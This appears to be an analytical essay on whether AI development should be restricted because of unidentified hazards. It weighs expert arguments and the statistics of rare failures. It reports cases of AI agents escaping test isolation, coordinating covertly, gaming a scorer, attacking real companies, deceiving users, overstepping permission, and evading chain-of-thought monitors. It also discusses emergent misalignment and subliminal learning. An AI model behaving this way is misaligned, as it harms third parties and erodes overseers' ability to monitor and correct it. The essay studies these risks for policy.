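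Forecasters' track records can't show whom to trust on such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

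On unknown unknowns, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a risk estimate must allow for the chance that the estimate itself is mistaken. People who put the burden of proof on regulators find this reasonable, but point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. Any figure for that probability would be partly a guess, and they don't think a government should restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

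A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who has been right. That seems true of most AI forecasts, but not of forecasts of extinction, for which track records are least informative.

A bigger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that if estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is above 1 in 1,000, they are also too unreliable to show that it is below that. Their case for leaving developers free therefore rests mainly on the principle about liberty. Someone who wants restrictions could appeal to a similar principle, since reasonable people may also object when a private company exposes them to a risk that nobody can measure.

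### Preparing for shocks of any kind

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. They develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as people adopt it slowly and remain in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

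Since experts will probably keep disagreeing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own predictions were wrong. These include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved organisations because, if thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all. Worms spread in the 2000s for a similar reason, since so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

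Resilience is probably the most constructive answer to unidentified hazards that this camp has offered. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or an AI agent launched it, and whether or not anyone predicted the method. Resilience therefore reduces part of u without anyone having to list it.

But resilience helps only if somebody is left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly and encouraging competition, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course, which assumes a warning would come in time. They also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment. However, OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the attack.

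Two months before that attack, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the argument from unknown dangers in their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks are "emergent and unknown even to AI developers", and that this could justify banning the sale of some products. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification when a government acts before clear evidence of harm. They want a still stronger one if the measure burdens companies for what criminals might do with the companies' tools, or bypasses the usual democratic process.

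Skeptics of restriction doubt that it would work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control more and more of what people may publish, and the skeptics ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where those controls would end.

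People who think the burden of proof belongs on those seeking restrictions point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later eased the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that officials can misjudge a technology, but encryption was never likely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

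Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that resilience is easy to achieve. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. They think government action might have reduced the harm. They also view testing models before release fairly favourably, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

### A demand that no evidence could meet

Suppose the company in the five-hazard model searches for a sixth hazard. If it finds one, a critic can say that the original list was incomplete, so there may be a seventh. If it finds nothing, the critic can say that the search was not thorough enough. The critic's claim is unfalsifiable because neither result can count against it, and the company can do nothing to lift a ban that depends on it.

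Sunstein similarly complains that the strong principle seems to impose "a burden of proof that cannot be met". Narayanan and Kapoor add that little evidence about extinction from AI could change anyone's mind. They cite the organisers of the 2022 tournament, who reported that few participants had changed theirs.

As with approval rules, a finite standard of proof answers the objection in principle, because a regulator could announce beforehand which results would count. But the answer is incomplete until someone knows how to measure u well enough to meet the standard.

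Placing the burden on those who would restrict can also make it impossible to meet. If critics must name a specific danger before a government will act, they can never win an argument about unidentified hazards. A fair version of this position would have to accept indirect evidence, such as a long record of serious surprises, and its supporters would have to say how much of it would change their minds.

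### Rogue agents or bad engineering?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, does not think the incidents of 2026 should change anyone's mind. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports a Fortune interview in which he said he was not worried at all about human extinction and had no concerns about the recent cases of AI agents attacking other companies. He said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them, and that the isolated environments meant to contain them were full of holes and horribly designed. He called such incidents totally preventable.

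If LeCun is right, the attack is evidence more about the listed hazards than about u. Engineers already knew that an agent might escape from a badly built test environment, so the remedy is a better environment. But this preventable failure happened at a leading developer, which weakens the case for letting companies continue until somebody else proves a danger.

LeCun also told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that he does not see them as dangerous because he does not consider them intelligent (Handelsblatt's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, 2026). That reason seems insufficient, because a system can break into computers without being intelligent in his sense.

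Members of the Trump administration have also played down the idea of rogue AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack, not "a bunch of agents". Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* (2026) points out that LeCun shared this diagnosis but saw no reason for fear, while Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they had done. Bessent's view fits liability better than prior approval. In September, according to Perfil, the Department of War posted a slogan calling for Americanism instead of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously.

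### Who would judge the proof?

LeCun told Fortune that he worried more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out, than about extinction. He had made the same charge in late 2025, after Anthropic published a report on a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, likewise accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

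Self-interested groups have used precaution in this way before. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked it against American competitors, who were much more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

Unidentified hazards make the problem worse because they give the judge more discretion. An official who blocks a model over a listed hazard can be expected to point to a test result. To block it over u, the official only has to remain unconvinced, and the company has no specific finding to challenge. A government could use this discretion against a rival of a favoured company, or against a developer that had criticised it. Narayanan and Kapoor already see the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control.

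A rich company can also afford to write a long safety case, while a university or small start-up may not be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that safety would suffer too, because if only a few companies had the expertise to build advanced models, only their employees would have the access that some safety research requires.

These are good reasons to limit the judge's power. A law could require written reasons, allow appeals, and exempt models well below the frontier. They are weaker reasons to have no judge, because moving the burden to the government leaves the power with the developer, which holds most of the evidence and decides how much to reveal. Accusations about motives don't settle the question. Anthropic may gain from strict rules, but LeCun runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he too has a commercial interest in how people see his rivals.

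### Waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments can neglect real risks by demanding too much evidence before they act. They compare some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when similar language helped delay regulation and protect industry. Such delay also rewards companies for not studying their own risks.

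The historical comparison is fairly strong for hazards that someone has identified. It is less useful for unknown unknowns, because people already suspected that cigarettes caused cancer and that burning coal warmed the planet, and the delay came from disputes over those suspicions.

Casper and colleagues want regulation to aim first to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and do not propose to regulate without evidence. They set out 15 goals for this kind of regulation and found substantial room for more such policies in the EU and in six countries, including the United States and China.

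*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), an article in *Science*, also recommends using policy to generate evidence. Narayanan, one of its twenty authors, makes the same recommendation in his own work with Kapoor. The two suggest judging every AI policy partly by its effect on what people can learn. Open models, for example, make research on risks easier, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

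The two camps therefore agree on much of what governments should do now, but disagree about what developers may do while the evidence comes in. Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard will leave some risks unaddressed, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want the standard to rise with the severity of the restriction. Evidence-gathering policies can help with an unidentified hazard if it causes a near miss or a small accident first, but they offer much less protection if the first sign of the hazard is a catastrophe.

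*Radical Optionality* argues that governments will also need years to build the capacity to gather and judge this evidence, so they cannot wait until AI is powerful enough to transform society before starting. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that even measures with support from both camps, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had not yet led to concrete federal action in the United States.

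## Have AI systems failed in ways nobody foresaw?

Supporters of stopping claim that a more capable AI system can fail in ways that earlier ones did not, possibly before anyone recognises a warning. AI systems have produced many surprises, but if the developer had listed the hazard and the safeguard against it failed, the mistake was in the p terms, not in u, the risk from unidentified hazards. So for each case it matters whether anyone had named the hazard, whether the developer thought a safeguard covered it, who found the failure, and whether it caused harm before it was found.

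### A model trained on insecure code

In 2024, researchers at the non-profit Truthful AI were studying how well language models can describe their own behavior. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. In one set, people chose gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 instead of a guaranteed $50. The resulting model described its own decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the examples never used words like "risk".

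Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a model trained on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with an unlabelled security flaw. When researchers questioned the model, it rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment at 40. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but in response to harmless questions it said that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, called this "a totally accidental finding".

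Betley and colleagues published the result in February 2025 and called the effect emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. Their controls suggest the model learned what the examples implied about the intentions behind the code. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

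Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising. The closest known hazard was that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which experiments had shown by 2023, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A developer worried about that would have tested the model with a request like the one for the napalm recipe, and the model would have passed.

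Later studies disagree about how serious the hazard is. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two. They argue that good practice, such as stopping training earlier, can avoid it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that some models had seemed to recover almost at once largely because of the length of the answers in the training data, a superficial feature. The measured rate also depends on who or what judges the answers.

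Other results are less reassuring. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes tests of three remedies that developers use in production. All three reduced the bad behaviour, but some contexts, including harmless ones, could still trigger it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think emergent misalignment is predictable before fine-tuning begins. They measured how close each test question was to the average training example in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Changing the format of the training examples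 while keeping their content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

However, this calculation came eighteen months after the discovery. A developer could have done it in 2024 only if it already suspected that training a model on flawed code might affect the model's advice about marriage. Emergent misalignment may have been foreseeable in principle, but a developer writing a safety case at the time would almost certainly have left it out.

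### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported another effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

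Researchers trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with emergent misalignment, and the student became partly misaligned too. They had already removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and the remaining data contained nothing recognisably bad. This matters because companies often train models on the output of other models and rely on filters to remove bad examples.

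A short calculation shows why the subject of the data may not matter. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount ε in a direction d. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The two models' outputs now differ by about εJd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

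d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training data is about. The calculation applies only to small steps from a shared starting point, and it doesn't determine how strong the effect will be. But it is simple enough that someone could have done it years earlier.

Researchers had a hint of this in 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from a student network's training images. The student still learned to recognise most 3s from the probabilities its teacher gave for images of other digits. But those digits had a visible connection to the missing one, whereas filtered numbers have no obvious link to a fondness for owls or a wish to harm people, so developers had no test for whether a model could pass on such traits through them.

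Follow-up work suggests the hazard is narrower in some ways and broader in others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer depends mostly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student largely prevents it. It also points out that earlier studies could not tell whether a student had acquired the teacher's preference for owls or had only become more likely to mention them. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the training questions cover enough subjects.

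Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The paper could not test this explanation on the OpenAI models in which the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

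Both discoveries support the claim that AI systems can have hazards nobody has listed. Neither hazard has caused any known harm, and developers can now test for both, so they belong among the p terms in a safety case written today.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but the trouble had started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, because it required files from the internet, which the agent couldn't access. The agent tried to reach the internet and failed. Within days, agents in separate runs were leaving each other notes on a shared internal service. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed examples of both the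 notes and the internet access.

On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents scanning OpenAI's research network during a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. The company took the service offline, tightened its controls and resumed testing on 7 July.

The next day, agents found a new way to communicate. METR and Redwood Research sent outside investigators, whose findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They divided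 up the research, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

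Someone had anticipated most of this. OpenAI had isolated the agents partly to prevent unauthorised access to the internet. It had spent a decade studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had documented 44 incidents in a report that May, including escapes from test environments and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. Months before the incident, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models closely enough during testing.

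OpenAI does not seem to have planned for cooperation on this scale. In its report, it calls the attack the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It now advises other organisations to assume that agents will share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. But outsiders had raised the general problem by 2024, when Clymer and colleagues told developers to examine how AI systems interact as well as what each can do alone. Some of the messages had been seen within OpenAI in May, but in early July the leaders who handled security incidents there did not grasp their significance.

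In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the model that did most of the work in the incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, so it was not unusually large. It seems to have stood out for its persistence, since OpenAI called it the "highly-persistent" internal model. A new kind of failure can therefore come from how a developer trains a model, and a rule that restricted only size might not have covered this one.

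### Break-ins that Anthropic found three months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

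Each model was told to break into a fictional target as an exercise, and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests. In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data. It eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

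Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. A third, more recent research model scanned about 9,000 targets, attacked a company it found that way, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

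Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the open connection, since checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is ordinary engineering, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder description, though it said it was discussing an outside review with METR. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, but three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence for a trend.

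### Unimagined dangers or broken safeguards?

The table includes two more cases from OpenAI, a model it shelved and a fall in how well it can monitor another.

| Case | Had anyone named the hazard? | Did the developer think a safeguard covered it? | Who found the failure? | Did harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Only a related one, weaker refusals | Probably not, as nobody was looking for it | Outside researchers, by accident | No |
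| Subliminal learning | Only in part | Filtering was the obvious safeguard | Researchers, in an experiment | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Escape, yes; mass cooperation, only in general terms | Yes, isolation | Hugging Face saw the break-in and OpenAI traced it | Yes, limited |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes | Yes, isolation | Anthropic, up to three months later | Yes, limited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and overreach | Yes | OpenAI relied on training and tests | OpenAI, before release | No |
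| GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability | Yes | Monitoring was itself the safeguard | OpenAI, before release | No |

Of the hazards behind these failures, only those that people had already named did harm. This small sample gives developers more reason to worry about the p terms than about u. An agent leaving its test environment is one of the oldest scenarios in AI safety, so nobody can fairly call the July attack unimaginable.

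But the answer depends on how broadly people describe the hazard. "An AI agent escapes" covers nearly everything that happened in July, and "AI causes harm" would cover every future accident. At the other extreme, nobody predicted that 700 agents would attack a particular company to learn about a scoring program, but nobody foresees any accident in that much detail. A fairer test may be whether the developer would have chosen different safeguards if it had known the specifics.

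By this test, Anthropic's incidents involved no unidentified hazard, because it had already decided to isolate its models but failed to do so. The July attack is a mixed case. OpenAI meant its isolation to hold against each agent separately, and a designer who expected hundreds of agents to pool their discoveries would have let them share less. OpenAI's working assumptions left out that part of the danger, but an outsider could have pointed it out. This supports outside review more than it supports a halt until someone can bound the risk from hazards nobody can imagine.

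The cases in the table are not a random sample, because people are more likely to investigate failures that resemble something they already fear. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for escapes like OpenAI's. An unfamiliar failure could go unnoticed in the logs for longer. Companies may also choose not to report a failure they find. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, who said he could not be sure the July attack was unprecedented because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

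### Steady progress and failures caught in time

Broad measures of AI capability have been much less surprising than these incidents. OpenAI accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If abilities grew as steadily as these measures, developers could extrapolate a short way ahead and prepare.

Some apparent jumps in ability may be artefacts of measurement, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and then to 0.97, the success rate goes from 3% to 35% and then to 74%. Someone who saw only the completed tasks would think a new ability had appeared suddenly, but they could have predicted it by tracking the success rate on each step.

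This argument is good evidence against the idea that AI progress is chaotic, but it applies only to tasks somebody has thought to track. Nobody was tracking whether agents would organise themselves, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it had not been clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A steady average also doesn't predict how a model will use its abilities.

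GPT-6.1 Astra clearly got worse in this respect, and tests caught the problem before release. In late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of this planned successor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article quoted by Mowshowitz, that the new model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. Jain said it would also press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

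Deception and overreach were already known hazards, and the tests found them before the public could use the model. This decision counts against the critics' claim that developers release whatever they build. But OpenAI learned of the problem only after training the model, and its previous model had been an improvement in alignment. Developers therefore can't assume that a new version will be safer than the last, even if the last one was an improvement.

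OpenAI also has evidence that its normal safeguards would have helped in July, when it had switched many of them off to measure what the agents could do. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to the same kind of test, attempts to compromise the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A system that OpenAI uses to review agents' actions also flagged many of the dangerous steps. If the normal safeguards would have helped, the July attack is stronger evidence of the risks of testing than of the risks of released products. But developers still have to test each new model to learn what it can do, so this offers little reassurance about the next one.

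### Will warnings keep coming first?

Paul Christiano expected strong signs of danger before any catastrophe, and the events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to escape before they succeeded, and they left notes for each other weeks before they organised an attack. OpenAI had at least two clear chances to investigate further. This fits Christiano's fear that the main difficulty would be how people responded to visible problems. There is less support for his hope that developers would pause when they saw one, since OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of its shared service.

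Continuing to detect such signs depends a great deal on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 records that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI says the agents were "highly explicit" in that reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scoring program. Without that reasoning, investigators would have had to infer a motive from the actions alone, and might have assumed that the agents were just stealing answers.

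Researchers from several AI companies warned in 2025 that this source of evidence was fragile, and it has since become weaker. In *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

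OpenAI's findings have limits. They come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to hide, and OpenAI saw no sign that the model was concealing messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That last figure is harder to interpret once monitoring becomes less reliable. Suppose Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitors had caught 80 of those cases. Forty flags for Astra could then mean 50 cases with equally good monitoring, or 100 cases with monitoring half as good. OpenAI has other tests that also favour Astra, so it may well misbehave less than Sol, but the flags alone cannot establish that. The same ambiguity would affect every later model that hides its reasoning better.

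The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing written reasoning. Several experts worried less about Astra than about competitors who might take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead the development of an industry-wide standard on the subject.

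Investigators also depend on AI to read the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Its main fault was that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. About 7% of the records they examined contained commands that agents had successfully disguised. The experiments were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people read the same records.

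The warnings of 2026 came from agents that mostly wrote down what they were doing and did not try hard to hide it from people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late, though this is a personal judgement and her team studied only about a week of activity. The fall in monitorability is firmer evidence, since OpenAI measured it and had reason to prefer a different result.

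### What a clean record can show

None of these failures was a catastrophe. The reported damage was limited to stolen credentials, copied files, unauthorised access and the cost of repairs. This is reasonable evidence that models like the current ones, with similar safeguards and access, are unlikely to cause a disaster on a given day. The evidence is particularly good for everyday use, where people have tried an enormous variety of requests.

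A clean record is much weaker evidence about more capable models. A system that cannot cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether or not it is trustworthy. In Clymer and colleagues' example, an infant's record of never stealing a diamond is no reason to hire him as a guard twenty years later. A clean record supports a claim about the next model only if earlier models had a real opportunity to do the same kind of damage and refrained for a reason that still applies. The isolation at OpenAI and Anthropic held in most test runs, but a more capable model may find a way through it that earlier ones missed.

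Extinction raises a further problem because nobody would be left to record it. Every generation that examines its history finds that humanity has survived, whether the danger was small or humanity was lucky. A long record of smaller accidents does not have this defect. If AI systems had caused many increasingly severe failures and developers had contained each one faster than the last, the record would be useful evidence of how people cope. The failures of 2026 became more serious between May and July, but OpenAI connected the July attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

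Most engineering faults never lead to a disaster, so people who want a pause are wrong to treat each incident as proof that a catastrophe is coming, as they sometimes do. If a locked-down network would have prevented an incident, the agents' strange behavior doesn't make it evidence of an unknown danger. But critics of a pause are also wrong to treat each recovery as proof that no catastrophe is coming. Richard Feynman made a similar complaint about NASA, which took the space shuttle's safe returns with eroded seals as evidence that later flights would be safe.

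## Can a probability be put on unidentified hazards?

The safety case in the five-hazard model succeeds only if u, the risk from unidentified hazards, is at most 1 in 2,000 for the year. Past surprises show that u is not zero, but listing them doesn't measure it. Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up, and engineers can bound a system's failure rate without knowing how it might fail. Each method depends on assumptions, at least one of which usually doesn't hold for a new AI model.

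### Failures seen only once

While breaking German codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind nobody has seen before. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. For failures, the Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ s / n

Here n is the number of failures so far, and s is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a developer has logged 200 chatbot failures. Some types occurred dozens of times, but 12 occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

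This is because a failure picked at random from the log has a 6% chance of being one of the 12, in which case it would be new to anyone who had seen only the other 199. The 6% is a share of failures, not of conversations, so if the chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations, a new type of failure will occur about six times in a million conversations.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software releases. It treats each beta tester's report as a random draw from the population of users, and describes s/n as a conservative upper bound on the share of users who will encounter a defect that testing missed. In one simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true figure of 27.7%. But although it was conservative on average,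 it was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of runs, so a developer who needs a dependable limit has to add a margin for sampling error.

The estimate also ignores severity, as they acknowledge, so a crash on the sign-in screen counts the same as a cosmetic glitch. A catastrophic failure type that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly be missing from the log and would hardly change the 6%. If every type in the log had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, however serious the missing types were.

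Good–Turing also assumes independent draws from a population that doesn't change. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, because people tend to report a defect once however many users it affects, and because an archive covers many versions of the software. Public lists of AI incidents have both problems. Fixing a bug also changes the population, since it may expose other bugs that it had been hiding. Improving an AI agent may have a similar effect, because if the agent used to give up halfway through a long task, no one could observe what it would do near the end.

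Security testers use the same estimate when they run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), it measures the probability that an attacker will find a weakness the testers missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources and no better tools than they do. A red team could use it for attacks on an AI model, but the result would not hold against attackers more skilful than the team.

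*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning by also counting situations that a system has met too rarely for anyone to rely on it there. This seems sensible, since having seen a situation twice is little better than never having seen it. The change makes the method more useful for finding gaps in everyday performance, where failures are common enough to count, but it does not help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

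### Long runs without a failure

A developer could instead test the system many times and count only whether anything went badly wrong. If each trial independently has a chance p of failure, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p ≤ about 3 / n

As with drug trials, the bound covers hazards that nobody has listed, but it requires many trials. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. In the five-hazard model, bounding the yearly risk at 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 separate year-long releases of the same AI model without a catastrophe.

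*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

Two papers in 1993 showed how quickly such testing becomes impossible. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years.

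They also asked whether engineers could reach the target sooner by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They imagined an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is:

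t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for a year without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for a second year without failing. The assessor can be 95% sure of about 19 more failure-free days. With only this kind of evidence, someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

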